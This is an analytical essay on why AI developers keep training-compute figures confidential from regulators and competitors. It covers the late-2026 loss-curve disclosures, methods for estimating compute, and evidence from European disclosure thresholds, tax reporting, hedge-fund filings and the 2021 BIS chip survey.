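Outside evaluators can also leak information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk is lower when evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment, because less of what they read has to pass through METR's computers.

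On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic in a letter what the redactions in METR's report were based on. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers (White 2026). Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

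Anthropic thus withheld from Parliament information that it had shown to METR. METR's staff worked in Anthropic's offices and accepted its right to redact their report, whereas a parliamentary committee normally publishes the evidence it receives, and parliamentary privilege would protect a member who revealed a secret in debate. The difference in treatment therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic was worried about the committee's influence over regulation. Committees can also take evidence in private, and White did not say whether Anthropic would agree to that. The committee would learn more about Anthropic's motive by inviting it to show the figures to a few members at its own offices, with no copies leaving the room, than it did from Anthropic's refusal to send the report.

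## What firms publish about compute and what a leaked report would add

Leading AI developers used to publish the figures that Anthropic now redacts. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the training compute (about 3 × 10^23 operations). Google did the same in 2022 for PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train.

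OpenAI stopped publishing its training compute with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Two months after the GPT-4 report, Google left the size of PaLM 2 out of its report on that model.

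No government required training reports at the time. President Biden signed his executive order more than seven months later, and EU negotiators agreed on their compute threshold that December, so a duty to report can't explain OpenAI's silence. OpenAI may have expected regulation, since European lawmakers were already debating rules for general-purpose models, and it may have worried about lawsuits over its training data. But the timing suggests that competition was reason enough to keep training compute from the public. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have told an agency in confidence, and fear of regulation could have become a second reason since.

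### How much developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they made 100 pieces of information public. Nine concern compute, including the operations used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, and how the company divides its computing power between teams. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and collected public information about the six that didn't, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

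Part of that fall may come from the researchers changing many of the indicators and adding new companies. But some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 operations, but it gave no such figure in 2025. Its 2024 model had used about a seventeenth of the compute that triggers the EU's rules, so fear of regulation is an unlikely explanation unless its newer model was far larger. AI21 was also among the three most transparent companies in 2025, so it hadn't lost interest in disclosure generally.

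Some firms have probably not published their training compute simply because they neglected to. Several companies revealed theirs for the first time in 2024, after the researchers asked them to submit reports.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The sample isn't random, because Epoch AI chooses models by criteria such as technical advances and citations. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. These numbers overstate secrecy about compute, since a company can publish its compute figure without publishing its code. According to the Index, however, American developers have not directly reported training compute for recent models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold parameter counts, dataset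 sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

The companies that disclose most tend to sell mainly to other businesses. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history. Meta published the training compute of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, but its score then fell by half and it issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. This pattern fits the idea that firms disclose less because they fear competitors, since IBM isn't racing to build the largest model and has less to lose by disclosing. But business customers also ask their suppliers for documentation, which would produce the same pattern.

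The paperwork involved in reporting can't explain why firms keep their compute figures secret. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already know how much compute each model took and could publish the figures immediately.

### Publishing the total and hiding the run

Companies are much more open about their total computing power. Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing and put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so even the published total is open to interpretation. OpenAI announced its Stargate data centers in January 2025 with a headline figure of $500 billion.

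These totals reveal little about any one training run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion between July and September 2026. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so three months of spending would pay for about 70 such runs. But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so a competitor that knows only the total can't tell whether Anthropic did twenty large runs or none.

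Companies have limited choice about disclosing their total spending on compute. Securities law requires them to tell investors about large commitments, and a big data center needs permits, a power supply and a site that anyone with satellite images can inspect. Companies withhold how they divide their machines between training, experiments and customers, which outsiders can't see. Competitors would want this information, but so would regulators, because the legal thresholds apply to individual runs or models, not to total spending. Withholding it is therefore consistent with wanting to keep it from either group.

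### The disclosures of late 2026

In the last two weeks of November and the first week of December, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of what they had long kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) came first and released OpenAI's *perplexity* figures. These measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

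Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. On December 4 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), remarking that "labs rarely share this kind of data". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that his charts include three models Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

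These charts give a rival that had given up on better pretraining a reason to return to it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, but a large improvement beginning with GPT-5.3. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is harder, because they split text into tokens differently and test their models on different texts.

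Neither company published the compute behind each point on its curve. A rival that had those figures as well as the curves could calculate how much improvement OpenAI gets from each extra operation and how much it would need to spend to match the next model. The published curves have therefore made a leaked compute figure more valuable.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The limit covers later training as well as pretraining, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Anthropic didn't say which models were below the limit or give their exact figures.

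McCandlish accepted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. He used the disclosure to argue that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, and that regulators should lower it to 10^25 even though this might affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that hid its compute mainly to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer this information. But the disclosure also made Anthropic look good to investors while it was preparing to sell shares, by suggesting that it gets more out of its chips than its rivals do.

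OpenAI's publication had also put pressure on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI and added that it had shared more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too, and Kaplan published Anthropic's four days later. This resembles the unraveling that economists predict, in which one firm's disclosure makes another's silence look worse. Kaplan himself said he published them to respond in kind and to help the companies agree on measures for slowing down.

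### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have a separate reason to hide their hardware. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, so a Chinese company that had obtained restricted chips would want to hide this from the American government even if its competitors already knew.

DeepSeek, which releases the weights of its models, published unusually detailed figures for its V3 model in December 2024. The model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that many in the reported time, each chip would have to run at about a third of its standard peak speed, which is normal for a large run, so the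 figures are consistent with each other. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the released weights, but not the number of tokens.

They don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100 chips and could not discuss them because of the export controls. Wang gave no evidence, and his company worked for DeepSeek's American competitors. Later that year, DeepSeek disclosed in material accompanying a *Nature* paper that it also owned A100 chips, another restricted type, and had used them in preparatory work.

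DeepSeek published the size of a training run but said little about its total hardware, while American developers say more about their total hardware than about individual runs. Each kept quiet about the figure more likely to cause it trouble. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to publish, because the low cost of training V3 brought it enormous attention. A Chinese company's silence about its chips is therefore poor evidence that it fears competitors, and its publishing a small figure for one run does little to show that it is generally open. In the Transparency Index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points, although all three had released the weights of their main models.

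### What outsiders can already estimate

A leak adds less if competitors already have a good estimate of a developer's training compute. When a developer doesn't disclose this figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the number of chips and the training time, or by counting operations from the model's design and data, as Stanford HAI explains. If neither method is possible, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

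Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true figure is probably within a factor of about three, ten or thirty, respectively. If a "likely" estimate is 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^25 to 10^27. A leaked report would replace this hundredfold range with one number.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a cluster much more accurately. Epoch AI's analysts look at satellite images and permits, and infer a site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. With Nvidia's next generation of chips, the same power would support roughly one and a half times as many operations per second. An analyst who knows only the power supply might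 therefore be wrong by a factor of two, and may not know which company is renting the machines.

Chip sales and model prices are less informative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This total helps show the limit on what all developers together could be doing, but it doesn't identify any one company's runs. A model's price and speed can suggest how many parameters it uses for each token, since larger models cost more to run, but the company may be selling at a loss or a large profit. Even counting the models above a threshold is difficult. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and warns that the true number is probably higher because developers don't publicly document all of them.

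Anthropic's December statement provided a rare check on outside estimates. McCandlish wrote that people had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models took. Analysts who infer compute from a company's spending or its models' test scores can easily overestimate it if the company has found more efficient methods. A leaked report would let competitors correct this error.

### From a compute figure to a model

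Suppose that a competitor learns from a leaked report that a run took 10^26 operations. It can try to work out the size of the model with a rule of thumb from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute, then

C = 6ND and D = 20N, so C = 120N²

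With C at 10^26, N comes to about 0.9 trillion parameters and D to about 18 trillion tokens.

Models whose developers published all three figures show how well this works:

| Model | Training compute | Parameters: inferred | Parameters: actual | Tokens: inferred | Tokens: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 51 billion | 175 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion | 405 billion | 11.3 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
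| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 166 billion | 37 billion in use, 671 billion in total | 3.3 trillion | 14.8 trillion |

The estimate is fairly good for Llama 3.1 and poor for the others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the rule existed and used far fewer tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 is a *sparse* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so the total can't be worked out from it. DeepSeek also used 400 tokens for each parameter in use, twenty times the rule's ratio, because some extra training is worthwhile to get a model that costs less to run.

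Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to infer a model's size from total compute. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Part of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of the six used in training. If half of the 10^26 operations went into reinforcement learning, the same calculation for the other half would give a model of about 650 billion parameters. A competitor would have to know how the developer divided its compute, which a single total doesn't reveal.

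This division also greatly affects what the model can do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149.

A leaked compute total would help a competitor even though it wouldn't reveal how the model was trained. If a rival's better model took ten times more compute than a company's own, the company learns that it may need more chips. If the two took about the same, it learns that the rival has better methods and that buying chips alone may not close the gap. A surprisingly small total could hurt the firm that leaked it more than a large one, because competitors would learn that an efficient method exists and is worth looking for.

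### From a start date to a finish date

A training run's start date can be more useful to a competitor than its size. A cluster at the BIS threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak, needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a leaked report showed that such a run would start on March 1, a competitor could expect it to finish around March 30.

Utilization is the main uncertainty. The run would finish around March 24 at 50 percent of peak and around April 8 at 30 percent. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, so the assumption of 40 percent is reasonable. As a rough check, the same method gives 69 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of peak, while the chip-hours Meta reported imply about 80 days on the same number of chips. Interruptions and slower periods would lengthen most runs in a similar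 way.

The end of a training run is only the earliest possible release date for a new model, because the company still has to test the model and may train it further. Even so, a competitor that expected a strong new model in early summer could release its own model sooner, cut prices, or sign customers to long contracts before they had a better alternative.

This inference requires a start date, the planned compute and the size of the cluster. BIS's proposed quarterly notice didn't have to include these details, so most of the danger would come from a leak of the company's answers to BIS's questions.

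### What a competitor would most want to know

| Rank | Part of the report | What a competitor could do with it | What outsiders already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training methods | Build an equally good model with less compute | Little |
| 2 | Future plans | Time its own runs, releases and contracts | Little |
| 3 | Test results of unreleased models | Learn which products and abilities are coming | Some, when companies publish them |
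| 4 | Training compute of past runs | Judge how much it would have to spend to catch up | Estimates within a factor of three to thirty |
| 5 | Location and size of clusters | Refine its estimates of total capacity | A good deal |

Methods come first because a competitor can use them directly. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If a company spends $40 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's current rate, and a quarter of this goes to training and experiments, a leaked method that made this work 10 percent cheaper would save a rival of the same size $1 billion a year. A leaked method could therefore plausibly cause a loss as large as the $1 billion in the earlier model. A loss that large is much less plausible when the leak reveals only how much compute a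 past run used, since knowing that a rival's spring run took 8 × 10^25 operations doesn't make anyone's next run cheaper.

A regulator can remove much of this danger by not collecting methods. BIS, for example, would have received detailed methods only if it had asked for them. It is harder to leave future plans out of mandatory reporting, because the reporting was meant partly to give advance warning.

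Test results rank below plans because a company reveals most of them when it releases the model. They would rank higher if they showed a failure, such as a disappointing run that delayed a product. The location of a cluster is worth little to a commercial rival that can buy satellite images. A foreign government planning sabotage might rank it first, especially if the report also described how the company guarded the site.

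### Do the figures go stale too quickly to matter?

Compute figures may lose their value before a leak could do much damage. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to You, and so doubles every six months. OpenAI's is growing threefold a year and doubles in under eight months. A year-old report on total capacity would therefore show a competitor a company a quarter or a third of its current size.

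The objection is fairly strong for total capacity and weaker for individual runs. Anthropic's spending has risen very quickly, but most of its 2026 models still took less than 10^26 operations, so figures for a single run seem to go out of date more slowly than figures for the whole company. Old figures are also more useful in a series. A competitor with two years of quarterly reports could see how often a developer starts large runs, how quickly the runs grow and how long the developer usually takes to release the result, and could use this to predict the next run.

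Future plans are most valuable on the day the company reports them and lose most of their value once the model is released, so going out of date doesn't protect them from an early leak. Secret methods stay valuable until competitors discover them or something better. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If other developers need about that long to catch up, a secret method gives a company roughly half a year's lead, though a company that keeps finding new methods can stay ahead for longer.

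Companies still treat old compute figures as sensitive, however. GPT-4 is more than three and a half years old, and OpenAI has apparently never published its training compute. No competitor would plan a product around that figure today. OpenAI may still be worried about lawsuits, or may not want to set a precedent for newer models. It has also now published GPT-4's loss, so the compute figure would help rivals work out how efficient OpenAI's training was and how much it has improved since. The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI would gain almost nothing by publishing the figure, so even a very small risk is enough reason to keep it secret.

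## How firms in other industries respond to confidential and public reporting

OpenAI loses nothing by keeping quiet about an old compute figure, so its silence can't show how much the company values secrecy. Companies in other industries have given up money or growth to avoid reporting, and economists have measured how much. Some of these cases also make it possible to tell whether firms were hiding information from the authority or from competitors, because a rule gave new information to only one of them.

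| Case | Does the authority learn more? | Do competitors learn more? |
|---|---|---|
| European companies that must publish an income statement | Hardly | Yes |
| Multinationals that must file confidential tax reports | Yes | Only after a leak |
| The EU's decision to make multinationals publish part of those reports | No | Yes |
| Hedge funds that ask to delay publication of their holdings | No | Only later |
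| Chipmakers that the US government asked for supply-chain data | Yes | Only after a leak |

### Staying small to keep accounts private

*Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) covers private companies in 12 European countries from 2003 to 2011. Small companies were allowed to publish very little. In five of the countries, including Britain and Germany, a company that grew to medium size also had to publish an income statement, which shows how profitable it is. A company usually counted as medium-sized once it had exceeded two of three limits, on assets, sales and employees, for two years in a row.

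All these companies already had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so publishing an income statement took little extra work and gave the government almost no new information. But it let competitors read the figures.

If companies ignored a size threshold, their number would fall smoothly as size increased, with almost as many just above the threshold as just below it. An unusually large number just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*, suggests that some companies have limited their size to stay under it. Bernard and colleagues compared the number of companies up to 2 percent below each threshold with the number up to 2 percent above it. They also checked what happened when governments moved the thresholds. After Britain raised its limit on assets from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, the bunching at £2.8 million disappeared.

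Growing past a threshold could also bring a compulsory audit, which cost a small British company about £6,000 a year. Bernard and colleagues could separate the effect of audits from that of disclosure because countries often set the two thresholds at different levels and required different disclosures above them. They estimated that having to publish an income statement made a company near a threshold about 4 percentage points more likely to be below it. If 100 companies would otherwise be split evenly around a threshold, four of the upper 50 shrink, or 8 percent of them. About 4 percent shrank to avoid an audit. There was no clear sign that companies shrank to avoid publishing a cash flow statement, which they probably would have done if paperwork were the problem.

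Two other findings suggest that the companies were hiding their results from competitors. Bunching at the income-statement thresholds became significant only from 2007, when EU rules put company filings online and rivals no longer had to visit a registry to read them. Bunching at the audit thresholds showed no such change. In Britain, profitable and fast-growing companies were more likely to be just below the threshold. These companies had little reason to hide their results from suppliers, who would have been glad to see them.

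The companies that shrank gave up about 6.5 percent of their assets on average. A company can do this by selling unpaid invoices to a finance company at a discount and repaying debt with the cash. Bernard and colleagues estimate that this costs a British company near the threshold between £5,460 and £7,280, or 7 to 9 percent of a typical year's income.

These companies were avoiding publication that was certain to happen. If they had faced only a 1 percent chance of a leak, spending 7 to 9 percent of a year's income to avoid it would have made sense only if the leak would cost them seven to nine years' income. Few small companies could lose that much because a competitor saw their profits, so a credible promise of confidentiality would probably have stopped most of the bunching.

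Some companies worried less about disclosing their sales. In an earlier study by Dedman and Lennox, which Bernard and colleagues discuss, nearly half of medium-sized British companies published their sales, although leaving them out of their published accounts would have cost only £100 to £250.

### Would AI developers bunch?

Staying under a compute threshold can mean giving up much less than staying under a limit on assets. A developer that planned a run of 1.06 × 10^26 operations could get below 10^26 by cutting the run by about 6 percent. That would save roughly $9 million in chip rental at the price assumed earlier, and would raise the model's loss by only about 0.3 percent, according to a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. But a developer that planned 3 × 10^26 operations would have to give up two-thirds of its compute or split the run. The European study therefore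 suggests that developers may trim runs planned just above a threshold, but it provides little evidence about runs far above it.

Regulators would also have trouble detecting this. Bernard and colleagues had more than 500,000 observations near the thresholds, while BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. Eight percent of 15 is about one company. The method could become useful if developers eventually train hundreds of models near a threshold, but a regulator would need data on runs both above and below it. Bernard and colleagues had the same problem with sales and employee numbers, which small companies in some countries didn't have to disclose, so they relied mainly on assets. A regulator that received reports only from developers above 10^26 operations might notice surprisingly few runs just over the threshold, but it would not know how many were just under.

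The fact that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train is also not evidence of bunching. Without exact figures, nobody can tell whether they came suspiciously close to that number, at 9.9 × 10^25 for example, or stayed well below it, at 3 × 10^25.

### Tax reports that competitors never see

Since 2016, many countries have required multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million to file a *country-by-country report* with tax authorities. It lists the company's revenue, profit, tax payments, employees and tangible assets in each country. The authorities share the reports with each other but must keep them confidential. This lets other countries' tax authorities see when a company books large profits in a low-tax country where it has three employees, without revealing this to its competitors.

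Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared EU multinationals above and below the €750 million reporting threshold, before and after the rule took effect. The companies that had to report raised their effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to the others. Evidence that they shifted less profit to low-tax countries appeared only in 2018.

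Hugger (2019), in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, studied more than 11,000 companies from almost 100 countries and found that the tax rates paid by companies subject to the reporting rule rose by about one percentage point. The increase was larger for companies that had paid low rates before the rule. Hugger found no such increase when repeating the test with an imaginary threshold at twice the real one, which suggests that the result doesn't come simply from comparing larger companies with smaller ones. The companies' total tax payments did not rise, possibly because their revenue and profits also grew more slowly than those of companies below the threshold.

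Some companies seem to have changed their operations to make the reports look better. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, followed multinationals' European subsidiaries from 2012 to 2018. In six countries with favorable tax rules, including Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, companies that had to report increased their investment in tangible assets by about 2 percent of a subsidiary's total assets, relative to companies below the reporting threshold. Their spending on labor there grew about 5 percentage points faster. De Simone and Olbert interpret this as an effort to justify the profits the companies were already booking there. The companies also reduced their number of subsidiaries, especially those lower in their corporate structures.

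Fear of a leak could explain these changes. Joshi mentions the 2014 leak of Luxembourg's private tax rulings, which embarrassed many companies. To test this explanation, De Simone and Olbert excluded companies that were publicly listed, owned well-known brands or appeared in the Luxembourg documents. The results generally held without them, and De Simone and Olbert report that Joshi also found no support for the leak explanation.

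These tests are better evidence about companies' fear of newspapers and customers than about their fear of competitors. But fear of competitors is unlikely to explain why the companies paid more tax, because paying more hides nothing from competitors. The companies were most likely reacting to what the tax authorities could now see, so a report can change a company's behavior even when it stays confidential.

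### Bunching below a confidential threshold

Hugger also found that some multinationals avoided the tax reports by keeping their revenue below the threshold. The number of companies with revenue between 90 and 100 percent of the threshold was 12.6 percent higher in 2016–2018 than in 2010–2014. The increase reached 21 percent in 2018, or about 50 extra companies. General growth in revenue could explain part of the increase, since the number of companies just above the threshold also rose. To allow for this, Hugger also compared the number just below the threshold in 2016–2018 with a smooth curve fitted to companies of other sizes in the same years, and found a larger excess of about 28 percent.

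In *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, Hugger (2024) notes that Joshi's own check found no significant bunching of companies just below the revenue threshold, perhaps because it covered too wide a range of revenues. De Simone and Olbert acknowledged a slight irregularity at the threshold and repeated their tests without the companies just below it.

Hugger's sample contains only about half of the roughly 7,000 multinationals that filed reports for 2018, so the 2024 article also suggests that the true number of avoiders might be about twice the number in the sample, or about 100 companies. Around 1,750 of the companies that filed had revenue of no more than one and a half times the threshold, so in that range roughly one company avoided the report for every 17 or 18 that filed.

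If fear of competitors were the only motive, a confidential report should cause little bunching. The remaining explanations are fear of the tax authorities and the work of compiling the report. Hugger says the main results can't separate these two, but differences between companies help. The excess was about 20 percent among companies with below-median tax rates and 4 percent among the rest. It was also smaller among companies with many foreign subsidiaries, although their reports should take the most work. Both patterns fit fear of the tax authorities better than they fit avoidance of the work.

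Reporting to a tax authority is more threatening than reporting to BIS would have been, because a tax authority can demand money directly on the basis of what it learns. BIS would have had to write a new rule or use its export controls. AI developers might therefore react less strongly to confidential reporting to BIS than multinationals did to these tax reports. The European Commission is more like a tax authority because it can fine developers.

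Developers might also change what they do to make their reports look better, as the multinationals did in Ireland and Luxembourg. A company that had to tell a regulator how it protected its model weights might improve the protection first, which would make the reporting rule useful even if no official acted on the answers. The company might also make less useful changes, such as moving compute from a reported stage of training to an unreported one.

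### What publication adds

In 2021 the EU gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the cost of publishing information separately from the cost of reporting it to authorities. On the evening of June 1, its negotiators unexpectedly agreed to make large multinationals publish a shorter version of their country-by-country reports. Tax authorities already had the full versions, so the deal gave them no new information.

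Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024), in *How do investors value the publication of tax information?*, examined the share prices of 687 European companies that would have to publish tax information. Over a period of up to three days, the prices fell 0.48 to 0.65 percent more than normal market movements would explain. The companies lost €47 billion to €64 billion in market value, or roughly €68 million to €93 million each.

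Companies most exposed to public criticism were among those that lost more, perhaps because investors expected them to avoid less tax. Highly profitable companies and those that had previously published less detail about where they did business also lost more, and competitors would learn the most from their reports. Müller and colleagues conclude that damage to reputation and damage from competitors both mattered, and that neither clearly outweighed the other. The figures therefore overstate the loss from leaks to competitors. They also reflect what investors expected in the first few days, not what publication later cost.

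Müller and colleagues acknowledge that publicity can also lead to tighter rules, but argue that this would happen only if the public criticism were severe enough.

Even so, the estimate shows why confidentiality matters to companies. If publication would cost a company €80 million, a 1 percent chance of a leak would cost it €800,000 on average. Confidentiality therefore removes nearly all of the cost of publication, but it doesn't reduce the extra tax that better-informed authorities may collect. This fits what companies did under the confidential rule, when most filed and many also paid tax at higher rates.

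Comparing the confidential reports with other public ones is harder. European banks have had to publish country-by-country figures since 2014. Hugger cites a study by Overesch and Wolff in which the banks' effective tax rates rose by 2.5 percentage points, a larger increase than in the studies of confidential reports. But banks differ from other companies in many ways, and their public reports also gave tax authorities new information. De Simone and Olbert describe the research on banks, including *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, Outslay and colleagues, 2020), as having mixed results and suggesting only a modest effect on tax avoidance.

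The share-price estimate isn't a reliable guide to how much an AI developer would lose from a leak. With the same percentage fall, a company valued at $1 trillion would lose about $5 billion to $6.5 billion, well above the $1 billion used in the earlier model. But part of the multinationals' loss came from the embarrassment of paying little tax, and a leaked training-compute figure wouldn't obviously embarrass a developer in the same way. The developer's shares could even rise if investors learned from the figure that it trained its models more efficiently than they had thought.

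### Hedge funds that ask for a delay

American investment managers with more than $100 million in certain US securities, mostly shares, must report these holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter on Form 13F. The SEC publishes the reports, but a manager can ask it to keep some holdings confidential for a limited time, usually no more than a year. The manager then discloses them in an amendment. The SEC sees these holdings from the start, so the request hides them only from the market.

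Researchers can use the amendments to test whether the funds had valuable information to protect. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) found that the confidential holdings performed better than others for up to 12 months. The funds also took longer to build these positions, which were often in companies that investors had little reliable information about. If other traders had seen the purchases partway through, they could have bought shares before the fund finished and raised the price. *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?* (Tang, 2013) found that the confidential positions outperformed by 5.2 to 7.5 percent over a year and took about three times as long to build as the funds' other positions.

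Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013), like Tang, found that confidential positions earned unusually high returns while they stayed secret. Managers were more likely to request secrecy for shares that were hard to trade, where other traders could most easily profit by buying first.

An advantage of 5.2 to 7.5 percent on a secret position of $1 billion is worth $52 million to $75 million. Disclosure would not have cost the fund that whole amount, because some of the shares would have done well anyway. But the advantage shows that the funds were usually protecting something valuable, and that a request for confidentiality can be sincere.

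*Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* finds that funds that keep secrets from their own investors, by contrast, did no better than open funds, and did significantly worse than funds with similar strategies during the financial crisis. This suggests that they were taking risks their investors couldn't see. Investors have a claim to know how a fund handles their money, much as a safety regulator has a claim to know about a dangerous model, but rival traders don't. The hedge-fund evidence therefore supports taking an AI developer's request for secrecy from competitors seriously, and being more suspicious if the developer also wants to withhold the information from the safety regulator.

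The comparison with funds works best for planned training runs, which are most sensitive before the model comes out, much as a fund's purchases are sensitive until it finishes buying. A regulator could borrow the SEC's approach by keeping a developer's plans confidential and publishing the compute figure a year after release. Developers might object even to that, since OpenAI still keeps GPT-4's compute figure secret. A developer may lose less from an early leak than a fund would, because competitors can copy a share purchase within minutes but would need chips, money and months of work to respond to news of a training run.

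### The chip data request of 2021

The closest precedent in American government is a request BIS made in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. It asked companies that made or bought chips to answer a questionnaire by November 8 about their inventories, order backlogs and production technology. It also asked chipmakers to name the three largest customers for their main products and give each customer's share of sales.

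Answering was voluntary, and companies could mark their answers as confidential. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government would have to consider requiring answers if companies did not cooperate, and the administration indicated that it might use the Defense Production Act.

The request caused alarm in South Korea and Taiwan. Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC make chips for companies that compete with each other, and a contract manufacturer that reveals one customer's orders may lose its other customers. Intel, an American competitor, had announced earlier that year that it would expand its contract chipmaking, so it would have valued the same customer data. Korean companies also worried that buyers who knew their inventories could bargain for lower prices.

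TSMC submitted one public file and two confidential ones on November 5, and said it had not disclosed any data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large Korean chipmakers, answered around the deadline. Korean media reported that they also left out customer information and described their inventories by broad product type. The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker, and never invoked the Act. In a summary published in January 2022, it reported that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

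The companies' answers partly fit a fear of leaks, since the companies confidentially gave BIS some information that they kept out of the public files. But they withheld the customer data even from the confidential files, which a company that trusted BIS and feared only competitors would have had less reason to do.

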